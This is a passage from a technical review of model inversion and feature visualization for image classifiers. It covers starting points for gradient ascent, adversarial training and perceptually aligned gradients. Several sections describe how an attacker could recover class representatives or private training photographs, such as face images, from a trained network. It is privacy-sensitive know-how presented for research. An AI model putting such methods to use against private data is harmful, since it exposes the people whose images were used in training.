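Part of the span argument also holds for deep networks. If the first layer computes weighted sums Wx, with one row of W for each unit, the chain rule gives ∇S_c = Wᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to those sums, so every step is a linear combination of the first layer's weight vectors. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) describes how changing a layer's input at right angles to all of its weight vectors leaves its output unchanged. In the AT&T network with 3,000 hidden units, the image keeps its starting values along at least 7,304 of the 10,304 directions. The argument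 is of little use for convolutional networks, because they apply small filters at every position and so usually compute more sums than there are pixels.

The weight vectors can also contain noise left over from their random initialization. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lie exactly in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a linear combination of training inputs, so it changes the vector only within the subspace. The component orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

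This leftover noise enters the gradient. Let the input have d dimensions, ℓ of them outside the data subspace, and let k of the network's m hidden units be active at the current point. Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient outside the subspace has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). They find that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST. If we treat the other 631 as empty and assume that half the units are active, the bound is about 0.45, compared with a length of about 1 for each unit's weight vector before training.

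The average of points in a flat subspace also lies in that subspace, so the dataset mean lies in the same subspace as the training images. The first inversion step moves the image off the subspace, in a pattern that depends on the network's random initial weights. The inverted image can therefore contain noise even when x0 has none, and this noise carries no information about the training images.

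Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change outside the subspace can flip the network's answer, and that the same direction works for every input. This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which they call a technical limitation of the proof. With d = 784 pixels and ℓ = 631 empty directions, it covers networks with at most m = 3 hidden units. Their bound on the gradient has no such restriction. Consistent with the theory, their experiments with three-layer networks found that shrinking the first layer's initial random weights made the networks harder to fool outside the subspace, with almost no effect inside it.

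Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, also reduces the leftover noise. After T steps with step size η and decay strength λ, the noise has fallen to (1 − ηλ)^T of its original size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 37% of it remains after 20,000 steps and under 1% after 100,000. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore give inversions with different amounts of static if their owners trained them differently.

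In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) dispute that random initial weights are the main cause. They argue that if training runs to full convergence, what remains of those weights no longer contributes. In their model, each cluster of data also has a random offset outside the directions that carry the signal. The network learns from these offsets, so it remains sensitive in those directions whatever its initial weights. In their simulations, a smaller initialisation or weight decay helped only slightly. Both accounts may be right, since Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation matters in practice, where training always stops after a finite time.

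They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three image sizes. Going from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels increased the number of input values from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension rose only from about 21 to 23. Larger images took a smaller change per pixel to be misclassified. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, but their classifier was linear. The newer result is more relevant to inverting deep networks, and it suggests that higher resolution gives the search more ways to raise the score without making the picture more realistic.

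This analysis treats the data manifold as flat or nearly flat. Haldar and colleagues estimate that MNIST has between 13 and 38 dimensions locally, far fewer than the 153 flat directions above. A curved surface can have few dimensions and still extend in many directions, just as a circle is one-dimensional but lies in a two-dimensional plane. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

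A classifier's outputs on real data do not determine its gradient away from those data. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses this to alter a linear classifier by adding a multiple of a pattern u to its weights. The pattern covers only directions in which natural images do not vary, such as the outer pixels of MNIST, which are always black. The altered classifier performs the same on real digits, but a plain inversion would fill the border with u. This would not stop an attacker who knows the covariance Σ, because Σu = 0, so multiplying by Σ removes the pattern.

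*How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues that extends this freedom to curved manifolds. In principle, someone can change a network so that the part of its gradient at right angles to the data takes almost any form, without changing the network's outputs on the data. Two networks that agree on every real image could therefore produce different pictures from the same mean image. However, ordinary training does not set this part of the gradient arbitrarily. In the 2026 paper's experiments, it was "highly informative", so an attacker who discards it may lose information along with the noise.

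## ImageNet classes drawn from mean images

A linear classifier reveals only how a class differs from the average, so an attacker who starts from the dataset mean adds the average back. Researchers first used this starting point with deep networks to understand the networks, not to attack privacy. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "ostrich", "bell pepper" and "grocery store". The photographs are so varied that their average is an almost uniform grey, which contains far less information than the average of centred portraits. Researchers later replaced it with averages of small groups of similar photographs.

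### A zero image that stands for the mean

Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The zero image from which they began stood for the average training image μ, because the network's input was z = x − μ. From z = 0, they maximised

S_c(z) − λ|z|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In ordinary pixel values, this search starts at x = μ and has a penalty of λ|x − μ|², which pulls the image back toward the mean for as long as the search runs. The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior centred on the mean, with a variance of 1/(2λ) for every pixel value. Early stopping implied a similar prior in the linear case, but this one doesn't weaken as the search continues. The final step of adding μ back only converts the result to pixel values.

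The pictures showed several aspects of a class at once, including recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. They rarely showed one whole object, and the ostrich picture had several heads without bodies. Simonyan and colleagues didn't report the network's confidence in these pictures or results from any other starting point, so their experiment can't separate the effect of starting from the mean from that of the penalty.

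### High confidence from the ImageNet mean

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the experiment with AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and maximised the softmax probability P_c instead of the score. They started the search from the ImageNet mean plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, too little to notice.

Without a penalty, the search soon produced images that the network classified with more than 99.99% confidence, but they were mostly unrecognisable. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%. Starting from the mean therefore did not ensure that the search produced realistic images.

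The images became more recognisable when the researchers added penalties to the same search. In one version, they multiplied the image's difference from the mean by 0.99 at every step, so a change made at one step fades to 37% of its strength after 100 steps unless later gradients reinforce it. Average confidence fell to 98.6%. Another version used weaker decay, blurred the image slightly at each step and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels to the mean. With smaller steps and more blur, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the images were clearer.

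The researchers subtracted the mean from all these images before displaying them, so the pictures show only what the search added. This is a better way to judge the model's contribution than adding the mean back, as Simonyan and colleagues did. The mean still influences the images, because the starting point affects the direction of the search.

Different draws of the invisible noise produced visibly different pictures of the same class. Without the noise, every search would have produced the same picture, which might have been mistaken for the only possible result. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports even greater sensitivity in a model that predicts brain responses. Runs with identical random seeds diverged because of tiny rounding differences, although the images for a face-selective brain region stayed face-like. The kind of object that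 recurs across runs is therefore better evidence about a model than the details of any one picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images without using gradients or the mean. They altered images at random and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence. When they changed individual pixels, starting from random noise, median confidence across the ImageNet classes was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99%. When they used a small pattern-generating network to generate the images, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Most of these images were also unrecognisable, but many contained something typical of the class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish in the "starfish" image.

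Many of the images repeated one pattern many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. This helps to explain the scattered ostrich heads. If each extra head raises the score a little, the search will tend to add more heads rather than draw a body for any of them.

AlexNet has a different design from GoogLeNet, but it gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet. That is far above chance for 1,000 classes, so these images must contain features that both networks learned from the photographs. An unrecognisable image can therefore still carry information about the training data.

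Training a new ImageNet network to put fooling images in a separate class lowered median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same defence failed on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Total variation, blur and jitter

By 2016, researchers had several ways to suppress the noise. One is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

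TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|

A row of pixels that rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, whether it rises in one jump or in ten equal steps. A row of ten pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 9. The penalty therefore removes speckle but allows sharp edges. A penalty on squared differences would be 1 for the single jump and only 0.1 for the ten small steps, so it favours blurry edges. Blurring the image at every iteration also favours blurry edges.

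Jitter updates a randomly chosen window of the image at each step. If the image is 272 by 272 pixels and the network takes 227 by 227, the window has 46 possible positions in each direction, or 2,116 in all. Over many steps, this strengthens shapes that raise the score in any position more than patterns that raise it only when they line up exactly with the network's filters.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compared these methods by eye. Total variation gave equally good pictures with or without jitter. Blur worked just as well when they combined it with jitter and gradually reduced it during the search. But the colours remained unnatural and the fragments did not form whole objects. A penalty on neighbouring pixels does not control whether a background is blue or a head has a body.

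### Averages of fifteen similar photographs

In a 2016 study, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that one class can include very different kinds of picture, which they call facets. Bell peppers, for example, may be red or green, whole or cut open, alone or in a pile. The researchers suspected that an unguided search draws a different facet in each part of the image. To prevent this, they started the search from the average of a few training images that showed the same facet.

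Their network was a close variant of AlexNet. For each class, the algorithm has six steps:

1. Feed all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class to the network, and record the 4,096 activations of fc7, its last layer before the class scores.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
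4. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. In each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre to get a starting point x0.
6. Maximise the class score from x0, using total variation and jitter.

The result is ten pictures per class. This starting point is much more specific than the dataset mean, and it depends partly on the network, because the network's activations determine which photographs count as similar. An attacker would need photographs of the class to do the same, and an average of 15 private photographs would already disclose something about them.

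The researchers report that averaging 15 images worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200, but they don't show the comparison. A middle value is plausible. A single photograph keeps all its details, while averaging 15 reduces their independent details to about 26% of the usual strength, compared with 38% for the seven AT&T portraits of one person. A cluster contains about 130 images on average, so averaging 200 would often mix facets. The researchers tried nothing between 1 and 15 or between 15 and 50, so the best number could be quite different from 15.

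The pictures had more natural colours than those of earlier methods, especially in the background. Earlier backgrounds hardly changed from class to class, but the new ones clearly showed whether a scene was underwater or under a blue sky. The objects were also more often whole. For "grocery store", the ten starting points led to separate pictures of rows of produce, a checkout and the shop front seen from the car park.

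The "milk can" class shows the effect of the starting point. Another of the researchers' methods draws a single object by first producing a blurry shape in the middle and then sharpening the centre more than the edges. It drew one milk can with no relevant surroundings when it began from a random start. The average of 15 milk-can photographs has a blurred brown area, and the method drew a milk can on a table when it started from that image. The network and method were the same, so the new starting point must have led to the table.

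Nguyen and colleagues say the algorithm does not need the training set, because any collection of natural images can supply examples that strongly activate a class. They tested part of this claim with ImageNet's validation images, which also produced distinct facets. But those images come from the same source as the training images, so the test doesn't show how well an unrelated collection would work. Using other images also replaces one prior with another, since the attacker no longer needs the private photographs but still needs public ones that resemble them. Some later attacks on face classifiers and similar models use public images in this way. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of model inversion, describes an attack that averages several random public images and converts the average into a generator's starting code.

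### What survives from the starting image

In several of the 2016 experiments, the researchers changed the starting point but kept the model. In the most telling one, they grouped the validation images that most activated the "ostrich" class. Some groups contained few or no ostriches, and one consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The search often produced ostriches even when it started from the average of such a group. The ostrich must have come from the model, since the starting image did not contain one.

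Neurons deeper inside the network, which do not represent a single class, could override the starting point almost completely. One of them turned averages of human faces and of cars into similar pictures resembling a turtle wearing goggles. Images for the "restaurant" class depended more on the starting point. Some averages produced dining rooms by day or by night, and others produced plates of food.

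The starting point can leave content in the recovered picture that favours another class. Two of the "grocery store" pictures began from averages of fruit displays, and the network labelled them "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". As with the hartebeest and the impala, raising one class's score can raise another's. Some of the content in a recovered picture may have little to do with what distinguishes the target class.

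The researchers then tested what happens between facets. They chose two photographs, A and B, from different clusters of one class and blended them in eight proportions:

x0 = (1 − a)A + aB

with a between 0 and 1. The search usually ended in one facet or the other, not in a mixture. With ostriches, it drew either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. In one pair for "fishing reel", the search added more fish to a photograph of a fish instead of adding a reel, so the network seems to treat fish as evidence of a reel. Starting from stuffed or cut-open peppers, it drew whole peppers, a facet that neither photograph showed.

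Most of the evidence from these tests suggests that the pictures are not copies of the starting photographs. Copying was a possibility because an average of 15 photographs contains a faint version of each one, and the search could have strengthened one of them. The method would then be a form of training-sample reconstruction, with the samples supplied by the attacker. But even when the search started from a single unblended photograph, it redrew the main subject and changed the number of ostriches. From averages of 15, it often did not follow the strongest outline and drew the object at a different size. The colours and general layout survived better than the details. The researchers call these observations inconclusive, which is fair because they did not measure how closely the results matched the original photographs.

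### Does the mean lie closer to real images?

In a supplement, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a mean image may start the search much closer to the data manifold, where realistic images are easier to find. This is intuitive, since an average of beach photographs has sand-coloured and sky-coloured areas in roughly the right places, while random noise has neither.

However, their comparison of different averages suggests that closeness to the manifold is not all that matters. Starting from an average of 15 photographs worked better than starting from one, even though a single real photograph lies on the manifold by definition. An average of several photographs is usually off the manifold, as the centre of a circle is off the circle. A better explanation may be that averaging keeps the colours and layout but removes details that would compete with whatever the search produces. This fits the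 interpolation results, in which the broad scene persisted and the objects changed, but nobody has tested it directly.

Starting close to a natural image is also not enough without penalties, as the school bus labelled "ostrich" and the 2014 search from the ImageNet mean both show. The 2016 study used total variation and jitter throughout, and compared random and mean starts under similar penalties. This comparison supports the claim that the mean start improves colour and layout. However, the study did not report results for starting from an average of 15 images without penalties, so it does not show how much of the improvement would remain without them.

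All this evidence is visual, and the researchers acknowledge that judging the pictures is subjective. In the main comparison with other methods, they chose classes for which earlier papers had published images. That limits cherry-picking, but a blind test with human judges would have been stronger evidence.

### Later tests with a measured outcome

No published study appears to have measured how mean, noise and grey starting points compare on the same network. Two later experiments cover parts of this comparison.

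Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, observe that researchers commonly start from an average-centred image without evidence that this is best. They tested 27 uniform starting images, from black through grey to white, on ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. Their method alternated between raising the class confidence and rotating the image. For "soccer ball", every starting shade produced the hexagonal edges of the ball's panels. Judging by eye, they preferred starting values of 50 to 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, darker than the midpoint of 127.

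Their numerical support for this choice is weak. They first used entropy, which measures how varied the combinations of grey levels in an image are, but the results did not match their visual preference. They then switched to the entropy of the entropy maps, which peaked near 60. Because they chose this measure to match their preference, it does not independently confirm it. They did not test noise or a mean image as a starting point, and they used black starting images in their remaining experiments.

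A medical study gives better evidence. In *CCSI*, Ayromlou, Tsang and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a classifier new diseases or cell types without keeping the old patients' images. A network trained only on new classes tends to forget the old ones, so they used inversion to synthesise images of the old classes, starting each image from the mean of its class. They then trained the network on these together with real images of the new classes. The accuracy of the final network therefore measures how useful the synthetic images are.

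The experiments tested variations of the method on small microscope images of eight types of blood cell, which the network learned two at a time. The table gives the final accuracy over all eight types.

| Starting image | Inversion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean | With all penalties | 79.10% |
| Class mean plus noise | None | 68.60% |
| Gaussian noise | With all penalties | 63.05% |
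| Class mean | Without the penalty on layer statistics | 37.91% |

The penalty in the last row keeps the averages and variances inside the network close to those recorded during training, so it uses additional information about the data stored in the model. With this penalty, starting from the mean instead of noise raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. On these images, the class mean with added noise and no inversion was more useful than inversion from noise.

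The last row is a numerical counterpart to the fooling images of 2014. Without the penalty, inversion from the mean did much worse than the unchanged mean, so the search apparently destroyed useful information from the starting point. The model improved on the mean only when the penalty constrained the search, and the gain was then 10.5 points.

These results may not carry over to ImageNet. Blood cells of one type look alike and sit in the middle of the frame, which makes their average informative. Ayromlou and colleagues ran the comparison on the dataset where their method worked best, and they report one accuracy for each variation, without a range over repeated runs. On more varied images of kidney tissue, the full method reached only 28.0%, against 27.3% for a rival that also used synthetic images but did not start from class means. Ayromlou and colleagues attribute weaker results on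 two datasets to poor mean images. *Class Impression for Data-free Incremental Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the method, also found that replacing the class mean with noise reduced performance on heart ultrasound.

Accuracy after retraining and recognisability are different measures, and the target neuron's activation is a poor substitute for either. In the brain-response study, the clearest face from five runs did not have the highest activation. A future comparison of starting points would need to measure whether people can recognise the images, or how close the images are to real ones, as well as the score.

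### From mean images to average spectra

Mean images did not become the standard starting point. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that such methods had only "somewhat improved" the coherence of the pictures, relied on rules of thumb and extra settings, and still left a large gap in realism. By then they had turned to generators, which restrict every step of the search and so depend less on where it begins. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) searched a generator's codes from ten different sets of random starting codes. The final activations had a standard deviation of less than 10% of their value, so the starting codes had little effect on the activation reached, though the pictures could still differ.

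A generator makes it harder to tell what the classifier contributed. For this reason, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, avoided generators and used a different kind of average. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They fixed the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and let the search change only the phases:

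x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with r = E[|F(x)|]

Here F is the Fourier transform, r the average magnitudes and φ the phases. Averaging magnitudes preserves information that a mean image loses. If two images have the same stripes offset by half a period, their mean is flat grey, but their average magnitudes still show how strong the stripes are. But r contains no information about layout, so it can't indicate that a milk can is on a table. r also constrains the image at every step, while a mean image only sets the starting point.

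The constraint addresses a problem with newer networks. When Fel and colleagues applied an earlier method to one of these, a vision transformer, the resulting images had far more energy in fine detail than natural images do. With the magnitudes fixed, they needed only random cropping and added noise to get interpretable pictures. They describe their prior as minimal, which is reasonable compared with a generator, but it is still a statistic computed from real photographs rather than from the classifier.

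*VITAL* (2025) uses more information from real images. It argues that matching averages and variances is too simple, and instead matches the whole distribution of a network's internal features to that of real photographs. In two user studies, people found its images easier to interpret than those of other methods. Its images also scored much better than those of every method it was compared with when a separate model evaluated them.

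Other recent work has gone back to random starting images. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, penalises total variation and large pixel values, and shifts, scales and rotates the image at each step. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) also starts from random images and applies random transformations, because the search otherwise tends to produce fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Random starts avoid giving the search a picture to begin with, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases of their own.

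## Grey and Gaussian starting points on standard and adversarially trained models

In 2019, two research groups inverted adversarially trained classifiers, which resist small worst-case changes to their inputs. One group started from plain grey, and the other from random images with the colours and layout of the target class. Both produced recognisable pictures by searching pixel by pixel, without the smoothness penalties that ImageNet researchers had relied on.

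Adversarial training adds an attack to every training step. For each training image x with label y, the software searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss L, which is −log P_y, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to classify the altered image correctly:

min_θ E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δ| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change allowed.

### A grey start on CIFAR-10

Mejia and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10. A version of VGG16 and a residual network had standard training and reached 82.2% and 84.9% accuracy on validation images. A second residual network of the same design had adversarial training, which allowed changes of up to 10 out of 255 per pixel value, and reached 78.5%. The two residual networks differ mainly in adversarial training, although the adversarially trained one also trained for twice as long.

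The attack started from a uniform grey image, with every pixel at 128, halfway between black and white, and maximised the class score. The researchers preferred this to random noise because the search never removes all the noise, so a uniform start gives a crisper picture. In the linear case, noise survives because the search can't change the image in most directions. Other uniform shades also worked, but grey was best for most classes.

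Grey is also close to the dataset mean. The average CIFAR-10 pixel is about 125 for red, 123 for green and 114 for blue. An attacker who chooses grey for convenience therefore starts near the average colour of the data without seeing any of it. But uniform grey has no spatial structure, so any shape in the result has to come from the search.

The disadvantage of uniform starts is a lack of variety. The search is deterministic, so each shade gives one picture per class, and the shades gave only a handful of different pictures. Random starts produced a variety of birds, but with less detail. More varied birds would have needed stronger noise, which would have damaged the pictures further.

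When inversion started from a grey image, the standard VGG16 network produced sharp edges and lines with only a hint of the class. The standard residual network produced repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns. The adversarially trained network produced clearer pictures, each centred on one animal or vehicle.

The standard residual network labelled its image "bird" within 3 steps, while the adversarially trained one took 1,136. Mejia and colleagues conclude that a standard network has adversarial examples near almost any starting image. But each step was proportional to the gradient, and adversarial training tends to shrink gradients, so part of the gap may come from the adversarially trained network taking shorter steps. The number of steps therefore doesn't measure how far each image had to change.

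The final scores support their conclusion better. The bird image reached a score of 150 on the standard network and 44 on the adversarially trained one, compared with averages of 11 and 7 on training images. The picture made with the adversarially trained network, a recognisable bird, scored 21 on the standard network. That is well above the score of a typical training image, but the search on the standard network ended in a pattern that scored seven times as high.

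Searches on both networks also started from a training photograph of a cat. The standard network's search added more cats and destroyed the original shapes. The adversarially trained network's search kept the cat, exaggerated its typical features and blurred a person's foot and trousers in the background.

### From coarse to fine

A second version of the attack used a method from DeepDream, Google's image-generation software. The method shrinks the image, optimises the small version, enlarges the result and optimises again. Mejia and colleagues used four image sizes, each twice as wide and tall as the one before, with ten optimisation steps at each size, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

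This greatly improved the pictures from the standard networks, especially VGG16, because the search had to form the broad shapes before it could add fine detail. Pictures from the standard residual network still had several wheels or sets of antlers. Pictures from the adversarially trained network improved little, but the search could now start from noise and still produce coherent birds, including one like an ostrich and one like a hummingbird.

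Shrinking the image removes much of the initial noise. If each halving averages blocks of four pixels, it halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so three halvings reduce the standard deviation to an eighth. The remaining noise forms a few soft patches of colour, which are strong enough to make the results differ but too faint to spoil them.

### How close the pictures came to training images

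To judge the results, Mejia and colleagues looked for the training image closest to each recovered picture by comparing activations in the target network's last convolutional layer. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means identical direction, for this comparison. They then measured the pixel distance between the two images.

| Target network | Average similarity | Average pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
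| VGG16, standard | 0.99 | 132.5 |
| Residual, standard | 0.78 | 97.1 |
| Residual, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 82.4 |

The similarity measure depends on the network under attack. With VGG16, the images with the worst pixel distance had almost perfect similarity scores, and the researchers suggest that VGG16 cannot distinguish members of the same class.

Pixel distance has a different weakness in that it favours bland images. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 64. If the distances are root-mean-square differences on the 0 to 255 scale, two unrelated photographs would be about 90 apart, while the grey starting image would be about 64 from a typical photograph. In that case, the unmodified grey image would score better than the results of all three attacks.

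The pictures are better evidence. The adversarially trained network produced a bird with a blue neck and black body, and the nearest training images showed the same kind of bird. Planes appeared against blue sky, boats on water and trucks on roads. Dogs, whose backgrounds vary more, appeared against plain, contrasting ones. Advertisements on trucks and logos on planes were only blurred lines.

These images are class representatives, although the paper also describes the attack as reconstructing training images. According to its discussion, better measures are still needed to distinguish a specific training sample from a trend in the data. The paper's plot of pixel distance against robustness has only four points, two of which come from the same network at different stages of training.

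### Random starts with the look of the class

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to generate varied, realistic images, so they needed a different starting point for each one. They drew it from a Gaussian fitted to the target class:

x0 ~ N(μ_c, Σ_c)

x = arg min L(x′, c), with |x′ − x0| ≤ r

Here μ_c is the class mean, Σ_c is the covariance of the class's images, and r limits how far the search may move. In the linear case, the covariance corrected the direction of the search, but here it affects only the starting point. A draw from this Gaussian looks like a blurry scene. If most photographs of a class have sky at the top, most draws will too, but the colours and shapes vary.

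They used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and ran 60 steps per image. For ImageNet, they fitted the Gaussians to photographs at a quarter of the usual width and height, which reduced the number of values per image from 150,528 to 9,408. They then enlarged the samples.

The limit r was 40 for ImageNet and 30 for CIFAR-10. If the change is spread evenly over all the values in an image, each value can change by about 0.10 for ImageNet and 0.54 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search must therefore keep much of the starting image's broad layout on ImageNet, but it can replace almost everything on CIFAR-10.

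The researchers computed these Gaussians from labelled images of the target classes. An attacker would normally have no such images, and if the class is one person, they are exactly what the attacker wants. Given n images x_1 to x_n of the class, one way to draw a starting point is

x0 = μ_c + (1/√n) Σ_i g_i (x_i − μ_c)

where each g_i is an independent random number from a standard normal distribution. Every starting image is then a blend of real photographs, and with 1,000 of them, each typically contributes about 3% of its difference from the mean.

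Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reused the CIFAR-10 network in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* and reported that the Gaussians came from the test set. If so, the starting images contained none of the network's training photographs. They still contained the colours and layout of each class, which a person with only the network would not know.

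### A high Inception Score and a poor Fréchet distance

Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, which uses a separate image classifier called Inception:

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

KL measures how much the classifier's label probabilities for one image differ from its average probabilities over all images. The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images.

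On ImageNet, the classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator, and 331.9 for real training images. The comparison with BigGAN is loose because image size affects the score. BigGAN scored 233.1 on 256 by 256 images but 166.5 at 128 by 128. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's images scored 7.5, compared with 9.22 for BigGAN and 11.2 for real images.

The classifier's ImageNet pictures, however, scored worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, at 36.0 against 7.4. This metric compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better.

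The researchers attribute the discrepancy to their images being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so an image optimised for one classifier can also get a high-confidence prediction from Inception. BigGAN is instead trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, which should lower the Fréchet distance. This explanation is convincing, so 259.0 is poor evidence of realism.

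Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the CIFAR-10 network and got an Inception Score of 9.26, but a Fréchet distance of 56.7. They saw realistic overall structure with recurring local artefacts. Their results also bear on whether to maximise the score S_c or the probability P_c, since following S_c with some random noise added at each step improved the two measures slightly, to 9.77 and 56.3.

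### Separating the gradient from the start

A result may be recognisable either because the network's gradient follows visible features or because the starting image already has the colours and layout of the class.

The grey-start experiment is good evidence that the gradient supplies the image content. Both residual networks began from the same featureless image, and only the adversarially trained one gave consistently clear pictures. Santurkar and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes, let them change almost without limit, and obtained images resembling the target class, so the starting image did not need to contain that class's colours.

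The starting point still affects layout. When the search began from rough hand-drawn sketches of animals, it added realistic texture and kept the main outlines. The paper does not report scores for the unaltered Gaussian draws or for a search that starts from them using a standard classifier, so the starting point's contribution to the 259.0 is unknown.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. They adversarially trained two networks without labels, then generated CIFAR-10 images from Gaussians fitted either to each class or to the whole dataset. Using class Gaussians instead of the whole-dataset Gaussian improved the Fréchet distance from 41.80 to 36.44 on the smaller network and from 44.86 to 40.25 on the larger one. Class statistics helped modestly, but even the whole-dataset Gaussian contains the mean and covariance of real photographs.

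The blood-cell experiments in which the search had no penalty on layer statistics showed that a good starting point does not make up for a poor gradient.

### Why adversarial training changes the gradient

In the earlier example with two input values, the class means were (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05), and the best classifier gave the second value five times the weight of the first. An adversary who can shift each value by up to 0.05, half the gap between the second value's class means, can bring both of those means to 0 by shifting every input towards the other class. The second value then no longer helps to tell the classes apart, so adversarial training gives it no weight and the weights point along (1, 0).

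Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 86.8% to 84.1%, but the angle between the gradient and the direction of the class mean falls from 76 degrees to 3. The network no longer uses a weak clue that varied little, and the search now moves in the direction in which the classes visibly differ.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this idea to curved data manifolds. "Perceptually aligned" is the usual term for gradients that highlight features a person would recognise. Let f be one output of the network and u a small random change with variance σ² in every direction. Then f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f · u, and its average square is σ²|∇f|². If we keep only the part of u at right angles to the manifold, the average square is σ²|∇_off f|², where ∇_off f is the part of the gradient in those directions. The ratio is

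ρ = |∇_off f|² / |∇f|²

A small ρ means that the network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold. For small changes, this is the same as the network being relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold. The alignment score of Peng and colleagues equals √(1 − ρ) when both measures are computed with the same manifold.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, so it is less obvious why it should reduce ρ. Srinivas and colleagues explain this using a simpler kind of robust training that penalises |∇f|². This penalty is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing the on-manifold part eventually lowers accuracy. The off-manifold part can be reduced without changing the network's predictions on real images. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof for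 deep networks.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit the argument. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to random changes off the manifold than along it. Stronger robust training first reduced the off-manifold response and left the on-manifold response almost unchanged. Beyond a certain point, both responses and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like a diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x | c) at intermediate robustness. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise, so its estimate reflects what real images look like. The estimate is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier, which nobody can compute.

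The theory also explains the backgrounds in the grey-start pictures. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the class, and the distractor, which doesn't. An ideal classifier's gradient lies only in the signal. Water is part of the signal if it usually appears with boats, while a dog's varied surroundings are mostly distractor. When they added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, the effect of noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much smaller for an adversarially trained network than for a standard one.

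A classifier can associate a class with something other than the object itself. One of the networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained to distinguish horses from zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so it failed to turn zebras into convincing horses.

Training with random noise can also produce the effect, without adversarial examples. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, added random noise to the training images of ordinary classifiers. With the strongest noise they tried, the classifiers could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, though of poor quality. With a third of that noise, the shapes were hard to make out, though accuracy on clean images was almost the same. They argue that random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, so training needs more of it than of adversarial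 noise to have a similar effect.

### How far the alignment goes

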